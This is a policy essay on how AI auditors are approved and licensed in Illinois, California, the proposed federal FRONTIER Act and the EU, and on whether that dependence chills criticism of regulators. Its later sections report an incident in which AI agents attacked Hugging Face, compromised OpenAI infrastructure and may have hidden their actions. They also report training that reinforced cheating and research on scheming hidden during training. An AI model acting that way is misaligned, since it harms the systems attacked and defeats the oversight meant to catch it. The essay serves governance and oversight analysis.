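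The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes some duties on every developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but its audit duty covers only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these larger developers must each hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with technical experts in AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

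Illinois has no register, designation or licence for these auditors, so no body approves them. An auditor depends heavily on the developer, which chooses it, pays it and controls its working conditions. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state may also receive only a redacted version.

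State officials still have some indirect influence. A developer that fails to have an independent audit done as the Act requires faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. If the Attorney General argued that an auditor lacked demonstrated competence, the developer would have to defend its choice. Other developers might then avoid that auditor even though the state hadn't banned it. But the Attorney General would have to persuade a court, which is much harder than refusing to renew a licence.

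### How a duty to buy and a licence to sell could combine

California's laws provide for government approval of auditors but don't require any developer to hire an approved one, and SB 813 explicitly rules out such a duty. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, who don't need government approval. An auditor that wants to serve the leading developers has to consider both states' laws.

Developers will probably treat the states together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national compliance standard, because developers operate their models nationwide. A developer with one set of safety controls would prefer to have one auditor examine them.

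Suppose a San Francisco developer needs its Illinois audit for 2029. The auditor will check whether the company follows its safety framework, which California law also requires it to follow. If the company wants the report to address California's requirements too, the work seems to count as a covered audit, so the auditor needs to be on California's register. An unregistered auditor could then lose a contract that exists only because of Illinois law. There are so few developers of this size that a specialist auditor that lost two or three of them might lose most of its legally required work.

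A report written only for Illinois might not need a registered auditor. AB 1405 seems to be about compliance with Californian law, since registrants must list the California laws they audit under. It also exempts audits required by "any other statute" that became operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". Illinois's duty to hire an auditor starts in 2028. The exemption might cover Illinois audits if "effective dates" means the start of California's ban on unregistered auditors, which comes later, but might not if it means 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed in 2026 take effect. A court could also decide that "any other statute" means only Californian ones. Many developers would probably hire a registered auditor to avoid the dispute.

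Illinois law could make IVO designation commercially necessary in another way. It requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, and an IVO is by definition an auditor that California considers to have demonstrated expertise. A developer that hired an IVO could point to the designation if the Illinois Attorney General questioned its choice of auditor. If enough developers chose auditors for this reason, auditors would need the designation to do business, even though it is voluntary, and the broad clause about conduct would matter much more than it does now.

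Still, this depends on developers, who could decide that a well-known evaluator such as METR needs no certificate to prove its competence. Undesignated auditors also have a chance to establish themselves, because the first Illinois audits are due in 2028, when California may have only just begun designating IVOs. And a requirement to be on the register gives officials little power if they remove auditors only for serious misconduct. What developers require in their audit contracts in 2028 and 2029 will be better evidence than either statute.

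The compulsory licences that Newsom's expert panel recommended in November would remove much of this uncertainty. Officials could revoke a licence if an auditor lacked independence or expertise. Those grounds sound narrower than SB 813's, but officials and an auditor could still disagree about what counts as expertise, and an auditor that lost its licence could not continue auditing. If officials also assigned the audits, the state would control an auditor's income as well as its permission to work.

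### The FRONTIER Act: a federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

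The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. As in Illinois, this auditor would have to be competent but would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to continually assess whether their safety measures were adequate.

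Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license auditors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. The plan must ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a model meets this standard. An applicant with a stricter view of acceptable risk than the Under Secretary might struggle to get a licence, or might write its plan to suit the Under Secretary's view.

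The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after finding, for example, that the IVO's plan is misleading, that the IVO doesn't follow it, that new technology has made its methods obsolete, or that it is no longer independent of the industry. Because revocation is mandatory, officials can't spare an auditor they like once they have made such a finding. But they still decide whether to look for one, and the bill's list of findings is not exhaustive.

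One ground for revocation could make auditors more honest about developers. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. An auditor could therefore protect its licence by reporting weaknesses and recommending fixes. It might report every conceivable weakness, but the public would probably prefer that to silence. Auditors would get no similar protection for criticising the Under Secretary, for example by warning that the minimum federal requirements for safety frameworks are too weak.

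Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that campaigns for licensed auditors, praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when an auditor's work "does not hold up in the field". This defence is reasonable, because an auditor with no fear of losing its licence could sell worthless certificates. But the bill also contains a ground for revocation that depends partly on officials' opinion of the auditor's methods, which is less safe for critics than a ground that covers only failed audits.

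The proposal does include some checks. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, those reports would cover whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. The summary doesn't list their independence from the Commerce Department as a topic.

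The summary also describes an expedited hearing and court review for a developer that receives an emergency order restricting its model. It describes no equivalent for an IVO that loses its licence. General federal administrative law would normally give the IVO written notice, a chance to comply and the right to sue, but a small organisation might run out of money before it won.

If Congress passed the bill, much of the Illinois duty would probably disappear. The bill would stop states from imposing new third-party audit obligations on developers, and the summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among its targets. California's AB 1405 might survive because it mostly regulates auditors. An auditor could then need a federal licence to audit the largest developers and a California registration for any remaining audits under state law. Having two approving bodies instead of one makes an auditor safer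 only if either body's approval is enough to do the work.

### The European Union's three kinds of assessor

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities designate to check products against European law. These bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, including some that identify people from biometric data, before a company can sell them. They don't approve general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, and many developers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance.

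A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. If a body no longer meets the Act's requirements or fails to fulfil its obligations, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, but only after telling the body the objections and hearing its response. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also investigate and eventually withdraw a designation if the national authority doesn't act. These grounds are closer to a published checklist than California's clause about conduct is, so an authority would find it harder to use them against an auditor for an inconvenient opinion. The Act guarantees companies an appeal against a notified body's decisions, but leaves appeals by a notified body against the authority to national law.

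The Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. These experts must be independent of AI developers, but they are not independent of the Commission in the same way, since it chooses them and they work for it. The Commission might not reappoint an expert who annoyed it, and the expert would have no formal decision to challenge. The Commission can draw these experts from the EU's scientific panel, whose members may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work. That rule protects an expert's conclusions during an assignment but doesn't guarantee another one. The experts must also keep confidential information secret, so an expert who disagreed with the Commission could not freely publish the evidence.

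Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find anyone suitable. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the European Commission doesn't license or designate it. But the AI Office monitors whether signatories keep their commitments, including whether their evaluators are qualified and independent. An evaluator that the AI Office openly distrusted could therefore lose clients in Europe, much as one that the Attorney General distrusted could in Illinois.

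## How dependence on approval could change an auditor's conduct

The expectation that approval will make auditors more cautious rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Auditors will come to earn a large share of their income from work that needs approval.
2. The approving body will have discretion over who keeps it.
3. Some findings would hurt the approving body's interests. For example, an auditor might report that a standard the body wrote is weak, or that a model it cleared is dangerous.
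4. Auditors will foresee the risk to their approval and hold such findings back.

If all four claims are true, some auditors will tell the public less than they know, even if no official threatens them. Each claim is open to a serious objection.

### Will auditors' income depend on approval?

Auditors currently depend far more on AI companies than on governments. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and that OpenAI paid for them. California's laws don't require any developer to buy an audit, so losing approval there might do an auditor little harm.

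But this could change within a few years. Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Developers also have reasons to buy audits voluntarily. An audit can help limit their legal liability, and insurers could give them a financial incentive. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that insurers offer large discounts to developers that undergo credible outside assessments. Insurers would need a way to decide whose assessments are credible, and government approval would be a convenient one.

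Reforms that make auditors less dependent on AI companies could make those auditors more dependent on approval. Koivula and Tlaie want the leading companies each to pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to meet its criteria, use approved methods and later obtain formal accreditation. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, so the fund's approval wouldn't be government approval. But an assessor that lost it could no longer replace the income by finding another client, because most of the money for assessments would come from the fund.

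So the premise is a forecast. It is weak for METR, which relies mainly on donations, but plausible for a new firm founded in 2028 to sell legally required audits.

### Can officials really take approval away?

Officials who have to give reasons and defend them in court can't simply punish a critic. AB 1405 requires written notice before removal, and even SB 813's broad clause about an auditor's conduct requires reasonable doubts. An agency that withdrew approval the week after a critical report would look vindictive and might well lose in court.

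A right to contest a decision inside an agency may offer less protection than it seems to. In 1994 Congress required American regulators to let banks and credit unions (customer-owned banks) appeal against examiners' conclusions. Hill (2015), in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, collected the appeal records up to 2012. Examiners visited thousands of institutions every year, but the records show only about 250 decisions by the four regulators' appeal bodies, although the Federal Reserve's early records are missing. The institutions seldom won. The appeals committee of the National Credit Union Administration decided six cases and reversed one decision, which concerned a $5,000 grant. The examiners may usually have been right, but an auditor with a similar right of appeal could reasonably worry that it would lose.

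Officials can also lose an auditor clients without withdrawing its approval. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. In an essay in a doctoral thesis, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio find that clients prefer auditors that do better in these inspections. Clients should prefer better auditors, and that is partly why inspections are useful. But an AI auditor that expected a harsh inspection after criticising the inspectors would have a reason to keep quiet, even if its approval were safe.

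A government may also control access to the models. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, later gained access after a British minister reportedly lobbied for it. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. There is no sign that the White House was punishing the institute for a finding. But no law guaranteed the institute access, and few private evaluators have a minister to lobby for them.

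### Do officials have anything to fear from an audit?

Officials often have good reasons to want auditors to find problems. If a model they cleared causes a disaster, they will look much worse than if an auditor had warned them in time. Many also care about safety, which may be why they took the job. These reasons are strong when an auditor raises a problem privately, but an official who is grateful for a private warning may still not want it made public.

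*Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show why even a public-spirited regulator might secretly leave a weak bank open to prevent withdrawals from other banks. In the model, depositors can't judge banks themselves, so they rely on the regulator to screen out the bad ones. If the regulator closes a weak bank that it had let through, depositors learn that its screening is worse than they thought. They may then withdraw their money from other banks it had screened, even though those banks have no financial connection to the first.

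Something similar could happen if an auditor reported that a government had cleared a dangerous AI model. People would doubt that model and every other model that had passed the same test. An official might sincerely believe that the report would do more harm than good.

However, the public-interest case for secrecy is weaker in AI. A sound bank can fail because its depositors panic, but a safe AI model doesn't become dangerous when people stop trusting it. Even for banks, Morrison and White conclude that secrecy helps only if the regulator has a middling reputation. If its reputation is weak, they think it better to design institutions so that the regulator can't hide its mistakes. They also contrast their model with Boot and Thakor's 1993 model, in which regulators protect their reputations only for the sake of their careers and leniency is never the best policy.

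Some governments already have decisions and tests to defend. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department had effectively banned it. An auditor that later found Mythos 5 too dangerous for the approved customers would be criticising the administration as well as Anthropic. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not published it by September, which made it hard for outsiders to point out any flaws.

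The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also stopped publishing its research. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think a closer relationship could bring the centre more prominence and money. AP identified no altered findings, and CAISSI doesn't approve outside auditors.

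This makes the premise believable for a government that both clears models and licenses auditors. The premise is much weaker for California's Government Operations Agency, which neither clears models nor writes the tests that IVOs use. The agency could still dislike criticism of how it chooses auditors.

### Will auditors hold back?

An auditor's business depends on its credibility, so hiding a serious danger to please officials could damage that business. If the public found out, few people would trust the auditor's next report. Many evaluators also took up this work because they worry about dangerous AI. An organisation that makes an important criticism may also attract donors, staff and clients.

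Some evaluators may already censor themselves to keep their access to companies. The best evidence is an interview with Jefferson Public Radio in which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators are careful because they want companies to let them back in. She also asked what they were avoiding saying in order to keep their access and contracts.

But this evidence concerns AI companies, not regulators. It is also second-hand, the evaluators are anonymous, and being careful might only mean being polite. Evaluators could fear regulators less than companies, because a company can refuse access without giving a reason and an agency usually can't. They could also fear regulators more, because an evaluator shut out by one company can go to another, while there may be only one agency that can grant the approval it needs.

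Some credit unions say they fear retaliation by their regulators. Hill cites a 2010 survey by their trade association in which 21% of respondents said they had wanted to appeal against an examination but hadn't. Two-thirds of those, or about 14% of all respondents, said they feared retaliation by examiners, and nearly as many said they thought an appeal would make no difference. Hill warns that unhappy institutions may have been more likely to answer. The survey also doesn't show whether examiners retaliated. The comparison with auditors is imperfect too, because credit unions were defending their own ratings, whereas auditors are supposed to inform the public.

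Lawmakers evidently took this fear seriously, because they required the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, to include safeguards against retaliation by examiners when it set up its appeals process. But whether anyone speaks up may depend less on such rules than on who is in charge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* advises banks that now is "the ideal time" to push back when examiners are wrong, because senior agency staff want examinations to be more objective. That is sensible advice for a bank, but auditors who followed the same reasoning would criticise officials only when those officials welcomed criticism.

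Concern for its reputation also deters an auditor from suppressing some findings more than others. It would be a scandal if an auditor hid evidence that a model can help build a biological weapon, but probably no one would notice if it deleted two paragraphs about the weakness of an official test. Publishing those paragraphs would benefit everyone who uses the test, but only the auditor would bear the risk. The auditor's director might honestly decide that the organisation can do more good by keeping its approval.

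An auditor's conduct depends on how it expects officials to react. Auditors could be timid even under a regulator that would never retaliate, if they believe it might. If they never risk displeasing the regulator, they never find out that they were wrong.

### What a critical report could cost

Milad Pira of California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* that independence depends on whether an auditor can tell the truth without consequences, rather than on who pays it. A simple formula gives a rough idea of those consequences:

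**expected cost of a critical report = rise in the chance of losing approval × value of the approval**

Suppose a hypothetical auditor has revenue of $20 million a year and earns 70% of it from work that requires government approval. At a profit margin of 30%, that work earns $4.2 million a year in profit, so approval is worth $21 million over five years. If the auditor thinks a critical report would raise its chance of losing approval by 5 percentage points, publishing the report has an expected cost of $1.05 million.

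| Illustrative case | Yearly profit at risk | Value over five years | Cost of a 5-point rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue needs approval | $0.6 million | $3 million | $0.15 million |
| 70% of revenue needs approval | $4.2 million | $21 million | $1.05 million |
| 70% needs approval, and losing it closes the organisation | $6 million | $30 million | $1.5 million |

In the last case, the auditor can't pay its rent and core staff from the 30% of its revenue that remains, so it closes and loses the profit on its other work too. The real loss would probably be larger, because closing an organisation costs money and breaks up a team that took years to assemble.

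These figures ignore that money next year is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $21 million falls to about $16 million. But the formula also leaves out the wages and rent that an auditor might have to keep paying for months after losing its approved work.

The formula also fails for a nonprofit that earns no surplus, because it values the approval at zero even though the director presumably cares about the work. If losing approval would end $20 million of work a year for five years, a 5-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing it means an expected loss of $5 million of work. A director who cares about the work could therefore be more cautious about risking approval than one motivated by money.

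The 5-point rise is the least certain number, because nobody knows how officials would react to criticism. If the rise were a tenth of a point, publishing would cost only $21,000, and the argument would be much weaker.

The more an auditor depends on approval, the less it will risk losing that approval. Suppose a critical report would bring in $210,000 in extra work and donations. At 10% dependence, an auditor that cares only about money would publish the report unless doing so raised the risk of losing approval by more than 7 points. At 70% dependence, it would stay silent if the risk rose by more than 1 point.

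### Why the same profit can deter cheating and criticism

The idea that future income affects an auditor's honesty comes from financial auditing. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper from the same year explained how an auditor can come to have future income to lose. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) set out the reasoning. An auditor's first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Later audits are cheaper, so auditors compete for new clients by charging less than the first audit costs. For example, an auditor might charge $800,000 a year for an audit that costs it $1 million the first time and $700,000 after that. It would need two more years to recover its first-year loss and would make a profit only after that.

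Economists call these later surpluses quasi-rents. The auditor loses them if the client leaves, so the client can put pressure on it. But the auditor also stands to lose income from its other clients if someone catches it cheating. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent because they have the most such income to lose.

Simunic and Stein pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. They also found the connection between the size of this deposit and an auditor's ability to discover problems very vague. But the basic idea doesn't depend on falling costs, because an auditor has something to lose whenever it expects to make a profit.

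An auditor spends money on applications, documentation and staff to get approved, then recovers it over several years of approved work. An auditor with 20 clients can stand up to any one of them, but if all 20 need an approved auditor, it can lose them all at once by losing its approval. A larger auditor can therefore be more independent of its clients but have more to lose from offending the regulator.

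The profit an auditor earns from government approval also deters cheating. Suppose a developer offers an auditor extra work worth $1 million in profit to hide a dangerous test result, and the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that officials would find out and withdraw its approval. If the approval is worth $21 million, the expected loss is $4.2 million, so the auditor would expect to lose money by accepting. If the approval is worth $3 million, the expected loss is $0.6 million, so the auditor would expect to profit. Making auditors less dependent on approval would free them to criticise the regulator, but it could also make them easier to bribe. Which effect is larger depends on what officials punish in practice.

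Both effects are stronger when few auditors hold approval. Competition among dozens of approved auditors keeps their fees close to their costs, so losing approval costs each little profit. If only three hold approval and developers must hire one of them, they can charge more. In the illustrative case, raising the profit margin from 30% to 40% raises the value of approval from $21 million to $28 million, and the cost of the critical report from $1.05 million to $1.4 million.

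Accounting offers a partial parallel. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) find that Britain's Big Four audit firms earn higher profit margins than their smaller rivals. A lack of competition might explain this, but so might better staff or economies of scale. The higher margins also don't come from a cap on the number of licences.

Scarcity can also protect auditors whom the regulator can't replace. If this protection cut the added risk of losing approval after a critical report from 5 percentage points to less than 3.75, the auditor's expected loss from the report would be smaller than before, despite the higher profits. A shortage of expertise protects critics in this way, but if officials limit the number of approvals while ten qualified applicants wait, they can easily replace a critic.

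### Quieter ways to hold back

An auditor can avoid offending officials before it writes a report, by choosing tests that are less likely to find problems. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgment, that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of discovering a certain flaw and a 90% chance of reporting it if it does. The public then has a 72% chance of hearing about the flaw. If the auditor chooses narrower tests that have only a 40% chance of discovering the flaw, the public's chance of hearing about it falls to 36%, even though the auditor reports its discoveries as honestly as before.

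The easiest way for an auditor to protect its approval could be to use only officially accepted tests. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. The test examines how models handle requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. This is a useful finding, and an official test may well be better than an auditor's own. For example, Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. But an auditor might suspect that another test would reveal more and still not run it, because nobody could blame the auditor for using the official one.

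Professional habits may encourage auditors to focus on official procedures. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites research suggesting that audit professionals see compliance with auditing standards as the sign of a good audit, while DeAngelo's definition of audit quality emphasises detecting errors. An AI auditor could follow every official procedure and still miss a danger that the procedures don't cover.

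Dependence on approval could also affect whom an auditor hires. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology say that a proper evaluation needs experts in a range of subjects, such as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health. An auditor worried about its approval might hire another compliance officer instead of a researcher who is good at breaking official tests, and after a few years it might have no one left who could find the flaws it used to avoid mentioning.

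An auditor can also avoid awkward questions, and nobody will notice if those questions are outside its contract. O'Shaughnessy's group wants audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as their technology. Incentives inside the government could matter just as much. An auditor might ask, for example, whether officials cleared a model early because another agency wanted to use it.

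An auditor could make any of these choices without being afraid of the regulator. Official tests make reports easier to compare, compliance staff prevent mistakes, and narrow audits are cheaper.

### When the developer and the regulator want different things

A developer usually wants good news about its own model, but a regulator's preferences can vary. Bank regulators run stress tests to see whether banks could survive a crisis. Shapiro and Zeng, in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, show that a regulator may make these tests soft to encourage lending, or tough to discourage banks from taking too many risks.

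If an AI regulator wants auditors to expose problems, its power over their approval can help them resist pressure from the developer. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing a client by 20 points, and the client is worth $6 million in profit over five years. The report's expected cost is then $1.2 million. If the same report lowers the auditor's chance of losing approval by 5 points, and approval is worth $21 million, it has an expected benefit of $1.05 million. That leaves a net cost of $150,000, which a decent auditor might easily accept. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after reforms stopped clients from choosing and paying them.

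However, opposing pressures on an auditor don't necessarily balance out to produce accurate findings. An official who wants to look tough could reward an auditor for exaggerating. But the developer has a strong reason to challenge exaggerated findings, and usually the money and expertise to do it. Readers could then compare both sides' arguments.

A serious danger might go unreported if the developer and the regulator, who both have power over the auditor, want good news. Suppose officials have cleared a model and announced that it is safe, and an auditor then finds such a danger. By publishing the finding, the auditor risks losing its client, at an expected cost of $1.2 million, and its government approval, at a further $1.05 million, for a total of about $2.25 million.

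The same problem may affect criticism of the official test. If an auditor says the test is too strict, developers will probably support it. If the auditor says the test is too easy, the criticism may embarrass the officials who wrote it, and developers who passed may have to make expensive changes. Campaigners, journalists and any rival developer that had already met a higher standard might welcome the criticism, but they can help only if the auditor or someone else who knows about the weakness tells them.

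## What publication independence requires, and who can restrict it

A warning about a dangerous model or a weak official test can't help the public unless the auditor can publish it. Publication independence is the auditor's power to decide its own conclusions and publish them, including criticism of the auditee or the regulator. It consists of several separate powers, and auditors often have only some of them.

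### Seven separate powers

| Power | What the public may miss without it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A danger that nobody asked the auditor to look for |
| Reaching the conclusion | What the auditor really makes of the evidence |
| Setting the timing | A warning that arrives before people start using the model |
| Deciding redactions | The evidence behind the conclusion |
| Publishing unrequested findings | A danger the auditor came across while looking for something else |
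| Recording disagreement | The fact that the auditor objected to a redaction, or that others dispute its finding |
| Criticising the regulator or its standard | A weakness in a test that every approved auditor uses |

To publish independently, an auditor must control when its report comes out as well as what it says. If the developer can hold the report until six months after the model's release, customers will have used the model for half a year without knowing about a problem the auditor found.

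Auditors rarely choose their own question, because they check a developer against a standard that someone else wrote, so unrequested findings are important. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its safety framework might discover that the framework ignores a serious danger. If the auditor may only answer the question in its contract, it can report that the developer complied but not that the framework ignores the danger.

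An auditor can also have complete control over its conclusion without the public ever learning it. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI. Encryption stopped Google from seeing the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI then reported to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score, which was reasonable for a pilot meant to show that the method works.

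An auditor can exercise all of these powers and still consider the company's response. An opinion article in Financial Express argues that companies should be able to challenge errors and supply more evidence, since "correcting facts is not editorial control". The author objects to a company suppressing a finding because it dislikes the wording.

### What evaluators asked for and what companies agreed to

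The September letter from AI Evaluator Forum asks AI companies for most of these powers. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and to be able to publish their findings and evidence, describe the access they had, and explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board.

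The signatories would let a company redact material to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. Redaction would have to be time-limited, so the company couldn't delay a report indefinitely. But the letter doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over whether a passage threatens security. It would protect evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods", but it wouldn't give them an explicit right to choose the questions.

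The letter's signatories also want protection from retaliation by the companies where evaluators are embedded, including funding that continues after an unflattering finding. They don't ask for similar protection from a government that approves evaluators. An evaluator could have every protection the letter asks for and still have reason to worry about criticising an official test.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to promise to embed evaluators, have endorsed publication independence at least in part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence, according to Financial Express. METR's embedded staff can now publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, but OpenAI can still withhold some information from Apollo Research. An evaluator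 can't publish evidence it never saw, so limits on access can have the same effect as redactions and may be harder for readers to notice.

Good publication terms also don't remove an evaluator's reasons to please the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. The standard's check on evaluators' employment also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a company offers an evaluator a much better-paid job during the evaluation. The evaluator worries that he will lose both the offer and future invitations if his report is less than glowing, so he writes a favourable one.

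METR has acknowledged a milder version of this problem. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Evaluators who work without an invitation can choose any question and may have no duty of confidentiality to the company, but the company can still block their access. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that researchers asked for a legal safe harbour for good-faith safety research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications, partly to protect researchers who followed the rules from losing their accounts. Without such protection, an evaluator that publishes an unrequested finding may lose the access it needs to continue its research.

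### What METR could publish about the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public example of these powers being separated. Shortly before the investigation began, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, which might contain the cause of the misbehaviour.

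METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six were close to questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

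The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to address it

It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it.

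Apollo Research argued in July that outsiders need to examine training itself. As MINT Lab explains, Apollo expects some signs of scheming to appear partway through training and disappear before the final model, the version everyone tests. Developers can look for those signs, but outsiders can't check the developers' reports without access to the training data and intermediate models.

OpenAI published its own account of the training on the same day as METR's report. It described rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model, and wrote that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication, and its agreement didn't cover checking the claims. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing an unflattering finding, but the public received it without an independent check.

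Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist worked on the investigation. He told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the investigators had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report, and that it would use the experience to improve future investigations. The team had only six days to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so a broader investigation might have been much shallower. But even when a time limit keeps investigators from answering every question, it is no reason to stop them choosing which ones to answer.

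OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of METR's work. For example, METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the rest.

METR kept a useful power to record disagreement. It opened its report by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important and they couldn't agree on how to describe it, METR would have had to change that statement. Readers would then have known to be more cautious, even without knowing what was missing.

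In an unusually frank footnote, METR explains that its investigators knew they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It stands by its substantive claims, and the footnote doesn't show that it dropped a finding. Even so, the footnote is stronger evidence than anonymous remarks about evaluators being careful, because a named evaluator is describing how concern for access affected its own report.

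### Other limits on what METR discloses

METR had more control over its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public report.

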